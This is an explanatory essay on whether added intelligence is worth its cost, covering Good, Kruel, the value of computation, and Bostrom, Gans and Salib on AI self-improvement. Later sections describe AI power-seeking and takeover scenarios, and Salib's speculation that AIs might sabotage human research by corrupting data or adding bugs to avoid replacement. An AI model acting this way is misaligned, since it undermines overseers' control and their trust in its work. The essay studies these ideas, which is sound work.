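# When More Intelligence Is Not Worth Its Cost, and Whether People Overrate Intelligence

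## The two claims and what each would have to show

Intelligence is the ability to find good ways of reaching goals across many kinds of task. Because more of it usually helps, whatever the goals are, many writers on artificial intelligence expect an advanced AI system to work on making itself, or its successors, more intelligent. Self-improvement uses computation, energy and time, and it can go wrong. The cost claim is that at some point the next gain might not be worth the resources and risks to an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach goals, such as a person, an animal, a company or an AI system. The overrating claim, which is separate, is that people expect more from intelligence than it delivers. Some critics of AI forecasts make both claims, and argue that so few people ask about the cost because they overrate intelligence.

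### Good's intelligence explosion

The cost claim began as a reply to an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in machine intelligence because each improvement speeds the next. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. After that, he argued, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

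The 1965 argument is about ability and hardly involves cost. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed at the costs. He supposed that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but a further "small percentage increase in cost" would reach the level of the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The explosion, as Good pictured it, therefore depends on the steps just above the ordinary human level being cheap. He expected this because of how evolution had gone. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, he wrote, but only a million of those years passed in human form, so he concluded that the main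 problem was to reach the level of the lizard. However, the time evolution took over a step is an uncertain guide to what the same step would cost an engineer.

Good also noticed that a machine able to build a better one might not do so, because a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Later writers argued that almost any agent would want to be smarter. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012) that rational systems have certain "drives", including self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted cognitive enhancement among the instrumental goals, which an agent wants only because they help it reach something else.

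### Kruel's objection

Alexander Kruel, who blogged as XiXiDu, questioned that assumption in November 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he suggested that each increase in intelligence makes the next one take more computation. If the computation and time needed far outweigh the gain, a perfectly rational agent would use its resources better by pursuing its goals with the intelligence it already has, or by improving something else, such as the efficiency of its sensors.

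Kruel expected high costs because of how he thought discovery works. He compared intelligence to a searchlight for things that nobody yet knows to look for. A brighter light reaches further, but the discoveries may also lie further and further apart. An intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow much faster than the gaps, and Kruel saw no reason to assume this. He added that a machine must obtain the hardware, factories and human help for its early improvements using only the intelligence it starts with. A commenter replied that a machine with a convincing business plan could borrow the resources and repay them after improving. Borrowing would ease the timing problem, but if an improvement cost more than it returned, the machine could not repay the loan out of the gains.

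All this was conjecture, since Kruel measured neither the costs nor the gains. He wrote that "we simply don't know" whether intelligence quickly runs into diminishing returns, and concluded that the evidence did not justify putting the chance of an intelligence explosion comfortably above 1 percent. Part of his case is now out of date. He asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did so by playing against itself. Chess suits this method because a computer can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world. Kruel's more durable point was that many abilities need feedback from an environment that responds slowly, however fast the thinker is.

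Another commenter objected that general intelligence is useful by definition, since it is the ability to acquire, organise and apply information. A reply in the same thread, on Kruel's side, was plainly right that a useful thing can still take more resources than it is worth. Kruel's argument is limited in a different way, because it concerns an agent spending its own resources on its own goals, whereas Good imagined people asking a machine for a better design. By 2026 AI companies were using their models for a growing share of their coding and research, with people still directing the work and paying for it. A company may find an improvement worth buying when the model, if it had goals of its own, would not. Kruel thought that a machine with a simple goal might not try to reach it quickly, and one reader answered that people want fast machines and will build them that way.

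The possibility of an intelligence explosion, which Kruel doubted, still has serious defenders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, covers the challenges such an event would bring, including AI takeover and the seizure of power by whoever controls the AI.

### Returns that shrink, returns that stop and returns below cost

Some terms from economics make the dispute easier to follow. Suppose a traveller is looking for a cheaper flight. The first ten minutes of searching save £60, the next ten save £15, and the ten after that save £4. Each of these savings is a marginal benefit, the amount that one more unit of something adds. They show diminishing returns, because each ten minutes saves less than the ten before. The marginal cost is what one more unit uses up. If the traveller would pay £5 to have ten minutes free, each further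 ten minutes of searching has a marginal cost of £5. The traveller should therefore stop after twenty minutes, even though another ten would raise the total saving from £75 to £79, because the extra £4 is less than the £5 the time is worth.

The marginal benefit of intelligence is how much the next gain helps an agent reach its goals. The marginal cost is everything the agent gives up for that gain, including the best alternative use of the same resources. A gain in intelligence might be worth more than the electricity it uses and still be a poor purchase, if the better sensors Kruel mentions would do more good for the same money.

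Diminishing returns to intelligence do not by themselves imply that an agent should stop acquiring it, though people often assume they do. For example, the first unit of intelligence might add 1 to an agent's success, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Each unit adds less than the last, yet the total grows without limit. If each unit costs 1/10, the agent breaks even on the tenth and should stop there. If the cost keeps falling so that it always stays below the next gain, the agent should never stop. An agent can also have reason to stop when returns do not diminish. If every unit adds 3 and costs 4, the agent should not acquire even the first.

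Returns could also hit a ceiling, where they stop altogether because no further intelligence is to be had or because more of it makes no difference. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who studies the brain, has argued that a self-improving machine would run into limits on how big and fast computers can be. lukeprog (2011), in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, accepted that physical limits exist but replied that they leave room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. Good speculated in a note that a brain with too many neurons might meet problems of organisation it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large, but he bet against any ceiling on machines. A distant ceiling hardly matters to an agent deciding what to buy next, because the agent may have reason to stop long before reaching it, as the traveller stopped searching while there were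 still cheaper tickets to be found.

An agent has reason to stop adding intelligence when the marginal benefit falls below the marginal cost, and that point depends on how much is at stake. A commenter on Kruel's post illustrated this with a control program that needs a one-kilowatt computer cluster and makes whatever it controls 5 percent more efficient. In a robot vacuum cleaner that draws a few watts, the program would save a fraction of a watt and use a thousand. In a power station, it would save many times more power than it used. It would break even in a 20-kilowatt system, since 5 percent of 20 kilowatts is one kilowatt. The intelligence and the power it needs are the same in each case, so no single level of intelligence can be "enough" for every agent.

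An agent also needs to look more than one step ahead, because a step that isn't worthwhile by itself may be worth taking if it makes a worthwhile later step possible. To establish the cost claim for a given agent, one would have to show that no series of further gains within the agent's means is better than its other options. Evidence that a curve is flattening does not meet this demanding standard, though it is a start if someone can also say what the next stretch of the curve would require.

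The part of the curve in question also matters. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?*, a question posted to the same community, asks about returns around the human level and just above it. Returns could be high there and low much further up, or the reverse. Whether gains in that region also make later gains easier is a question for growth models, which were scarce when Good's argument became popular. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a defender of the explosion hypothesis, quoted a 2010 survey that found a "notable lack of models" of how an explosion could occur.

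### Thinking longer, better minds and more minds

An agent can become more intelligent by thinking longer about each problem, acquiring a better mind, or adding more minds. Longer thinking uses resources every time, but the agent can decide how much to do on each problem. A better mind, such as a larger brain or a newly trained AI model, takes a large investment up front, which the agent can spread over everything it does. More minds require more hardware or more salaries, and somebody has to coordinate them.

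These routes can partly replace one another, so a conclusion about one is harder to extend to the rest. One of Kruel's readers said that speed alone would be valuable, and imagined a team of clever people running at a thousand times normal speed on less than a watt. Another thought that even if intelligence has diminishing returns, an AI might become powerful by spreading across the world's existing computers. If either is right, a better mind could take too many resources to be worthwhile for an agent, yet it could still be worthwhile to add speed or copies. The routes are also sometimes hard to tell apart. Good remarked that if machines communicated closely enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

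The evidence covers the three routes unevenly. Longer thinking is the easiest to study, because researchers can vary how much computation an AI model uses on a question and check the answers. Animal experiments and studies of human test scores are mostly about better minds, within the fairly narrow range found in one species. The effect of more minds is hard to separate from everything else that changes when a society trains more researchers. A commenter on Kruel's post observed that some universities now have more scientists than there were at any time in the nineteenth century, without a steady supply of ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations. The commenter thought this was because the easy discoveries were made first. That may be right, but the comparison depends on an impression of which ideas are big, and it provides little evidence about what cleverer scientists would have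 found.

### The claim that people overrate intelligence

The writer Venkatesh Rao makes the overrating claim in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, which says the essential point about people who expect an intelligence explosion is "clever people overestimating the importance of cleverness in the grand scheme of things". Rao also took the sad or unimpressive lives of some people with record IQ scores as a sign that intelligence has diminishing returns. A few memorable lives are weak evidence of that, since nobody has counted the successful ones alongside them. They are also evidence only about what intelligence achieves, and the overrating claim needs evidence about how much people think it achieves as well.

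The other claim, that people overrate intelligence, is about belief. To show it, a researcher has to find out what people expect intelligence to achieve and what it does achieve, then compare the two on the same scale. The researcher also has to specify which people, because the general public, AI researchers and LessWrong readers may have quite different expectations, and an error in one group would not show that the others share it. The comparison is difficult because achievement also depends on circumstances. Kruel remarks, for example, that Einstein was lucky to be born when the time was ripe for great discoveries. Nobody can separate the effects of his intelligence and his timing by rerunning the history of physics with a less intelligent Einstein, or with an equally intelligent one born two centuries earlier.

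Overrating how much intelligence matters is different from overrating one's own intelligence. Psychologists have long studied how people judge their own abilities, but those findings bear on the overrating claim only if someone shows that the two errors go together. A man who wrongly thinks he is cleverer than his colleagues may believe that cleverness matters little compared with hard work and good connections, while a woman who is modest about her own intelligence may think that a genius could solve almost anything.

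Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose the next gain in intelligence would be worth 20 to an agent, and everyone correctly believes so. If it costs 30, the agent should not buy it, but nobody has overrated it. Now suppose people believe the same gain is worth 100. They badly overrate it, but if it costs only 5, the agent should still buy it. People could even underrate intelligence when more of it would not be worth its cost.

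The claim that people overrate intelligence could help explain why someone had overlooked its cost, but only independent evidence could show that the cost was too high. Clever people may well have a motive to think that cleverness matters, and people who feel less clever may have a motive to think that it doesn't, but neither motive affects what a further gain in intelligence would cost or be worth.

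## When a rational agent should stop getting smarter

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its simplest form leaves out the time and energy that choosing takes, which are what the cost claim is about. Economists and computer scientists began to account for both decades before Kruel argued against an intelligence explosion. They mostly studied how long an agent should think about one problem, but their reasoning also applies, with some care, to whether an agent should acquire a better mind.

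### The value of computation

Suppose a driver can take the motorway, which takes an hour, or a back road, which takes 40 minutes when it is clear and 90 when it is busy. She thinks the two are equally likely, so the back road takes 65 minutes on average, and if she had to leave at once she would choose the motorway. By thinking about the day of the week and the roadworks she has heard about, she could work out whether the back road is clear. She would then take it on clear days and keep to the motorway on the others, for an average of 50 minutes. The thinking saves ten minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than ten minutes. In general:

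value of computation = expected value of the action chosen after thinking − expected value of the action chosen now − cost of the thinking

An agent should keep thinking as long as some further computation (a piece of thinking) has positive value, and act once none does. A computation has positive value only if it might change what the agent does. If the back road took 62 minutes even when clear, the driver would take the motorway whatever she concluded about the traffic, so even a brilliant deduction would save her no time.

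In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) credit the economist Herbert Simon with pointing out that real people and firms have limited time and limited powers of deliberation. Simon mostly studied satisficing, which means searching until something meets a standard set in advance. For example, a house-hunter might take the first three-bedroom house under £300,000. Satisficing describes a good deal of real behaviour, but someone still has to decide how high to set the standard. In 1976 Simon stated the general problem as finding "the least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs". I. J. Good had already named this aim "type II" rationality in 1971, to distinguish it from perfect, or "type I", rationality. He defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

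Good had chess programs in mind. A program can't examine every line of play, so it has to choose which to examine and when to stop and move. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a working method, in which a program estimates how much a piece of analysis is likely to improve its choice before carrying it out. They tried it on the board game Othello, with encouraging results. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies their method to the kind of AI model behind chatbots, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to AI agents that operate software through its windows and buttons.

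The rule also limits how much an agent should think about a decision. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that if every computation costs the same, the average number an agent should perform is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about the back road would save the driver ten minutes. If each computation took her half a minute, she should perform no more than 20 on average. A rational agent facing a fixed cost per computation will therefore stop with probability one.

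However, there may be no upper limit on how many computations a rational agent performs before stopping. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each simulation slightly lowers its total utility. A success followed by a failure leaves it exactly as unsure as before, so it has the same reason to run another simulation. Successes and failures could alternate for any length of time, although longer alternations are exponentially less likely. An agent can therefore lose more utility by simulating than the decision was worth, even though it was right to continue at every step.

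Hay and colleagues showed that an agent tends to stop too early if it asks only whether the next computation is worth doing by itself, because it often takes more than one computation to change its mind. For example, someone who strongly prefers one of two job offers might stick with it after one discouraging calculation but not after two. Each calculation looks worthless by itself, even though doing both could be well worth it. An agent can safely stop if the next computation is not worth doing by itself now and would not be in any situation the agent could reach by carrying on. This is a more exact form of the requirement that an agent considering self-improvement look more than one step ahead.

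### Deciding how long to think

Applying the rule also takes thought, which leads to the regress problem. The driver has to estimate how much thinking about the roads would help, and she might then wonder how long to spend on the estimate, and how long to spend wondering about that. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best way to think about a decision is often harder than the decision itself. To pick the best sequence of chess analyses, for instance, a program would need a good idea of what each analysis would reveal, and getting that would take most of the work of doing the analyses. Good's procedure for chess was nearly practical but far from optimal.

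Perfect control over one's thinking can be worse than no control. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes this point about systems that already reason well, since such a system is likely to reach the same answer with less computation if it works on the problem directly. A modest amount of thought about how to think can work better than either extreme.

Russell and Subramanian avoided the regress by changing what the agent's designer tries to optimise. They asked which program, of all those a given machine can run, gets the best results in a given environment. An agent running that program has bounded optimality. The test counts everything the program does, including the time it spends deciding how to think. In a timed game, a program that deliberates too long over each move will run out of time and lose. One with a crude rule, such as looking four moves ahead and then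 playing, may well do better, and the agent doesn't have to justify the rule during the game.

An agent can actually meet this standard. The older standard in AI research was that a program should eventually produce the right answer, and Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program of that kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. They showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs for some simple kinds of machine, using an automated mail-sorting office as an illustration.

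Bounded optimality ends the regress because somebody else has searched for a good program before the agent starts work. The search still takes effort, but the designer does it once and the agent uses the result many times. An agent that rewrites itself is its own designer, so it has to do the search too, and again needs some rough rule for when to stop. Bounded optimality also takes the machine as given. An agent might have the best possible program for its hardware and still do better with more hardware. One would judge an upgrade the way the driver judges a few more minutes of thought, by comparing how well the best program for each machine performs and subtracting the price of the upgrade from the gain.

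### Whether people think further when more is at stake

If people weigh the benefits of thinking against the effort it takes, they should think further when a good answer is worth more. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) tested this with 120 students in Barcelona. In the game, two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens, worth five euro cents each. A player who chooses exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens, and if both choose the same number, each gets 10 extra.

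A player who ignores the opponent chooses 20. A player who reasons one step expects the opponent to choose 20, and so chooses 19. A player who reasons two steps expects the opponent to choose 19, and so chooses 18, and so on down to 11, where the reasoning ends. Alaoui and Penta then raised the bonus from 20 tokens to 80. The steps of reasoning stayed the same, but the reward for stopping at the right one was four times as large.

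The students chose lower numbers when the bonus was larger. Alaoui and Penta had sorted them into two groups, by field of study in some sessions and by a reasoning test in others. When playing against others in their own group, science students and high scorers lowered their average choice from 17.3 to 16.8, and humanities students and low scorers lowered theirs from 16.9 to 15.6. If each step of reasoning lowers the choice by one, the larger bonus produced about half an extra step in the first group and a little over one in the second.

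Some of that change may not have come from extra thought. Someone who chooses 17 instead of 20 gives up three certain tokens for a chance at the bonus. Ignoring ties, this choice breaks even at a 15 percent chance of winning the bonus when it is 20 tokens, and at just under 4 percent when it is 80. A student who had already thought of 17 and rejected it as too risky might choose it once the bonus went up. The results are consistent with people reasoning further when the reward is larger, but they do not show how much of the change came from reasoning.

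Choosing 11, the answer that standard game theory recommends and that students reach by reasoning all the way to the end, earned the least in nearly every version of the game. The best choices were 17 and 18, because most opponents had stopped after a few steps and there was no gain in being many steps ahead of them. A student who could follow the whole chain could still choose 17, but the later steps didn't help with that choice.

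Higher stakes can also make people think longer but not much better. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong, such as questions whose obvious answer is wrong. The largest possible reward was a hundred times the usual laboratory payment and more than a month's income, according to Enke's working paper. With that much at stake, the students took 40 percent longer to respond, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. More time probably does little for someone who doesn't know what is wrong with their first answer.

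### A worked example of stopping

A simple model shows how many improvements an agent should buy. Suppose a task is worth S if the agent succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent is certain to fail at first, and each improvement halves its chance of failure, to 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. The first improvement costs c, and each later one costs twice as much as the one before.

After n improvements, the chance of failure is 1/2ⁿ. The next improvement removes half of that, so its marginal benefit is S/2ⁿ⁺¹. Its marginal cost is 2ⁿc. Improvement n+1 therefore pays as long as

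S/c > 2²ⁿ⁺¹

If the first improvement costs c and the task is worth 1,000,000c, the agent should buy ten improvements. The tenth adds about 977c to the task's expected value and costs 512c. The eleventh would add about 488c and cost 1,024c. No later improvement is worth buying either, because each adds half as much as the one before and costs twice as much. After ten improvements, the agent's chance of failure is 1 in 1,024.

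If the task is worth a million million times as much as the first improvement costs, the agent should make 20 improvements. Costs rise so quickly that making the task a million times more valuable justifies only ten more improvements.

If each improvement instead halves the cost of the next, the cost falls exactly as fast as the benefit. If S is more than 2c, the first improvement is worth its cost and so is every later one, so the agent never has reason to stop. If S is less than 2c, the agent should not make even the first. The table gives the number of improvements worth making for these two cases and for two in between.

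| Cost of each improvement compared with the last | Task worth a million times c | Task worth a million million times c |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 10 | 20 |
| The same | 19 | 39 |
| A quarter less | 33 | 67 |
| Half as much | No limit | No limit |

An agent will therefore keep improving forever only if the costs of improvement fall at least as fast as the benefits. Such an agent can still use a limited amount of resources in total. In the last row, the costs are c, c/2, c/4 and so on, which never add up to more than 2c.

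The model is artificial in several ways. Unlike a real agent, its agent knows in advance what each improvement will require and achieve, and its success can never rise above 100 percent. The model also takes the value of the task as given, though much of the argument about self-improving AI is about how large that value could be.

### When an agent would prefer less intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) expected many agents to want cognitive enhancement as a means to their final goals, but he listed a number of exceptions. He argued that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. Agents with very different final goals would still have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

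Some improvements in reasoning have no practical use. For example, a person who never bets has little reason to remove inconsistencies from their beliefs about probability, and may save effort by leaving them alone. The inconsistencies would matter if the person did bet, because a clever bookmaker could offer a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need for intelligence of its own. If intelligence takes time and effort to acquire, or more storage and processing to run, an agent "might prefer less knowledge and less intelligence".

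Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an illustration. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has less need to process information, and it digests part of its own brain. The whole brain was worth maintaining only while the animal was swimming, so the right amount of intelligence can go down as well as up when an agent's situation changes.

An agent may have reason to avoid knowledge even when acquiring it takes no effort or resources. In standard models, information never has negative value, since an agent can always ignore it. Bostrom pointed out that these models assume other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. If others can, they may treat the agent differently because of what it knows, and it may be better off committing itself to ignorance. An agent might also have a final goal that involves not knowing something, like a reader who wants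 to be surprised by the end of a novel.

According to Bostrom, none of this would matter much in one special case. An agent with fairly unbounded goals can always use more resources. If it is also in a position to become the first superintelligence, it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which would let it shape the future of life on Earth and use whatever resources it could reach in space. Such an agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement.

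In the worked example, this amounts to making S astronomically large. Many more improvements are then worth making, but if costs keep doubling, the agent will still stop fairly soon. Even an agent that values enhancement very highly will keep enhancing itself forever only if costs fall quickly enough. Bostrom expected the cost of one important input to fall. He thought that once a superintelligence could build space probes that copy themselves, it could acquire more resources at very low cost, and might go on acquiring them even if the returns declined steeply. It could use some of them to build more computers.

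An agent with a modest goal would not necessarily stop earlier. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would have no reason to stop unless it had a better use for the resources or checking had some other downside that mattered to it.

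### Rivals

The first superintelligence would gain so much partly because it would have no equal. Competition can make an otherwise worthless improvement worth paying for. Suppose two equally matched firms compete for a contract worth 100, so each has an expected value of 50. Either can spend 30 on an improvement that guarantees victory over an unimproved rival. A firm that improves alone nets 70, and its rival gets nothing. If both improve, they are evenly matched again, and each can expect 50 minus the 30 it spent, or 20.

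Each firm does better by improving, whatever the other does, so both improve and both end up worse off than if neither had. A firm with no competitor would win the contract without improving, so it should keep its 30. Competition can therefore lead rational agents to buy intelligence that adds nothing to what they achieve together. Even when everyone is paying for more intelligence, it may not be worth the cost to them as a group.

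Rivals can also reduce the value of intelligence. If another firm has already signed a contract, being smarter no longer helps to win it. Bostrom noted that an agent might find that others had already taken the resources in space, and thought that other powerful agents would complicate its reasons for acting in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

### A successor with different goals

Besides using resources, an agent that makes itself more intelligent risks that the improved version will want different things. For an AI, this could be the biggest drawback.

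The economist Joshua Gans gave an early version of the argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He considered an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, in an economy where a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. The AI starts with no power and can use resources to gain it. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it took to gain, the AI continues until it owns everything, including what people need to live.

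Gans also assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would have no reason to hand anything over. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it would never switch the specialist on. But it would switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they would not gain power and it could withhold resources from them. The agent in Gans's model therefore refuses to seek power but goes on improving its technology, so the model gives no general reason to stop getting smarter.

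Gans acknowledged that a superintelligent AI might be better than people at designing a specialist that hands over the power it gains. But he argued that the specialist could never be sure its work was finished, so it might keep accumulating power in case it needed more. He was less confident in the assumption that an AI must create a separate agent to improve. If an AI could improve itself and keep its original goals, it would have reason to seek power after all, and he said his paper could not settle whether an AI could do this.

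Law professor Peter Salib tried to do without these assumptions in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He began with the usual reasons for thinking that advanced AI could be dangerous to people. A capable system might have almost any goal, most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and nobody knows how to ensure that its goals are the intended ones, a task known as alignment. Salib argued that an AI considering whether to create a more capable successor has the same reasons to fear it.

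Salib thought that an AI's attempt to avoid the danger by copying its goal into its successor could easily go wrong. If the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible itself, a successor with the same goal will also try to make them itself, and the two will compete for metal. An AI can also learn a different goal from the one its designers programmed. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which needed one key, in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When they put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

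A paperclip AI might similarly have learned to care about bending metal into the shape of a clip. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to care about casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would see it as a failure. The original could not copy its real goal into the successor, because what it has learned is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. Salib thought an AI that retrained itself instead of building a successor would run the same risk.

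How much this risk should matter depends on the probabilities. Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of achieving its goal as it is. A successor would have a 90 percent chance if it shared the goal and no chance if it did not. Leaving other drawbacks aside, the AI should build the successor if the successor is more than 44 percent likely to share the goal (40 divided by 90). If the successor's chance of success were only 42 percent, the AI would need to be more than 95 percent sure that it shared the goal. A small risk to the AI's goals can therefore rule out a small improvement but not a large one. Salib argued that alignment would be roughly as hard for AIs as it is for people, but he did not estimate how likely a successor would be to share the AI's goal.

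An AI would also have to notice the danger of improving itself before it could be deterred. Salib considered the six orders in which an AI could gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that could align its successors before it could build them would have no reason to delay building them. An AI that could build them before it saw any danger would start at once, and would stop only if it recognised the danger before it had solved alignment. Salib thought it much more likely that an AI would recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last, in which case it would choose to wait.

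Salib reasoned that the harder abilities seem to include the easier ones. To improve itself deliberately, an AI needs to be very good at AI research. It also needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system could pursue them differently, which is nearly all it needs to know to see the risk. Aligning a capable system is harder still, because most ways of building one do not make it aligned. Salib added that most people can follow the argument about dangerous AI, only a few can improve on the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

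Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI systems were about as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way". That condition makes the prediction hard to test, because companies decide whether to build the next system. The continued improvement of AI since 2024 is therefore little evidence of what the systems would choose. Salib also wrote that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did not seem very good at AI research. Models now do a growing share of that research while alignment remains unsolved. This fits his expectation that the ability to do AI research would come before a solution to alignment, but it does not show that a model able to improve itself would decline to do so.

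The argument is weaker for improvements that leave an agent's goals unchanged. An AI could acquire faster processors, more memory or better tools without retraining itself. Salib accepted that faster hardware would be relatively low-risk, but replied that the AI might have to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory to get it, and that a mind running at very high speed could develop new priorities. He had a similar worry about copies, since a large group can behave in ways that none of its members wants. These things could happen, but they seem less threatening than a successor with newly trained goals. An AI could also test a change on a copy that it can switch off, and after several safe improvements it might be better at judging the riskier ones.

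Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still hold the opposing view. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepted that reason but objected to the cost. The page also suggests that an AI might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. That would remove one of Salib's main obstacles, because an AI that could read its own goals would have a much better chance of passing them on.

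Rivalry could also lead AIs to improve themselves even if they would all prefer that none did, because each might fear being left behind. Salib suggested that AIs could find it easier than people do to agree to hold back, because there might be only a few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their code. He also thought the problem might be easier than an ordinary arms race. In the contract example, each firm wants to improve even if the other does not, but an AI that fears its own successor would be content to wait if it trusted the others to do the same.

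An AI that declines to improve itself may also soon be replaced by one that people have built, since, as Salib observed, companies tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. He speculated that AIs might sabotage human research to prevent this, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. An AI that could not prevent it would have much less to lose by building a successor that might not share its goal. If waiting reduced the AI's chance of achieving its goal from 40 percent to 5 percent, a successor with a 90 percent chance of success would be worth building even if there were only a 6 percent chance that it shared the goal.

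## Whether each gain makes the next one cheaper or dearer

The agent in the worked example of stopping could keep improving forever only if its costs fell at least as fast as its benefits. The example took those costs as given, but they depend on how intelligent the agent already is. A more intelligent agent may be better at finding further improvements, but it has also used up the easiest ones. Several people have modelled which effect is stronger. Some models let an AI improve everything its progress depends on, while others make it wait for laboratories, factories or people. For a few problems, there is also a proof of exactly how much improvement is possible.

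### Reinvesting intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that the dispute over Good's intelligence explosion is really about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much improvement each round of reinvestment makes possible in the next. In each round, an AI can use its intelligence to get faster hardware or better algorithms, and the improved AI can then do the same.

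He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. In the Chicago reactor this average, known as k, was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It doubled slowly because about 0.6 percent of neutrons come out late, and k would have been below one without them. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much it adds.

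Yudkowsky described what might happen if the equivalent of k for AI were below one, about one, or well above one. Below one, the result would be an "intelligence fizzle". For example, an AI might improve by the base-10 logarithm of the units of work it does on itself. A million units would produce a gain of 6. If the AI added that gain to its next effort, it would do 1,000,006 units of work and gain about 6.000003, so reinvestment would achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky imagined that in such a world people could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than one and would not be worth building.

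That is an extreme form of the cost claim, and AI is already more useful than that claim would suggest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who doubts that an explosion is coming, wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) that models were good enough for plenty of extremely valuable knowledge work.

If k is about one, AI progress resembles economic growth, which speeds up gradually as AI does more of the world's work. Yudkowsky thought k was more likely to be well above one, partly because of how hominid brains evolved and partly because an AI could use its discoveries to enlarge or speed up its own brain, which people have never been able to do.

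Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gave an example of an AI that improves forever but never passes a fixed limit, because each improvement is half as large as the one before. If the AI starts with an intelligence of 1 and first gains 1/2, it then gains 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and never reaches 2. Walsh was arguing only against runaway growth, and he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. The limit in his example depends on the size of the first gain, since the total approaches the starting level plus twice that gain. If the first improvement took the AI from 1 to 11, its intelligence would approach 21.

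Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can still add up to an unlimited total, as in the earlier example of gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. But such growth can be very slow. At one improvement a day, an AI that started at 1 and gained 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 would need about 34 years to reach 10 and roughly 750,000 years to reach 20. In practice, unlimited growth can therefore be as disappointing as limited growth. Neither series comes from measurements of AI, so the exchange shows only that diminishing returns are compatible with either kind of growth. Yampolskiy added that an AI might get better at finding improvements, in which case its gains need not shrink at all.

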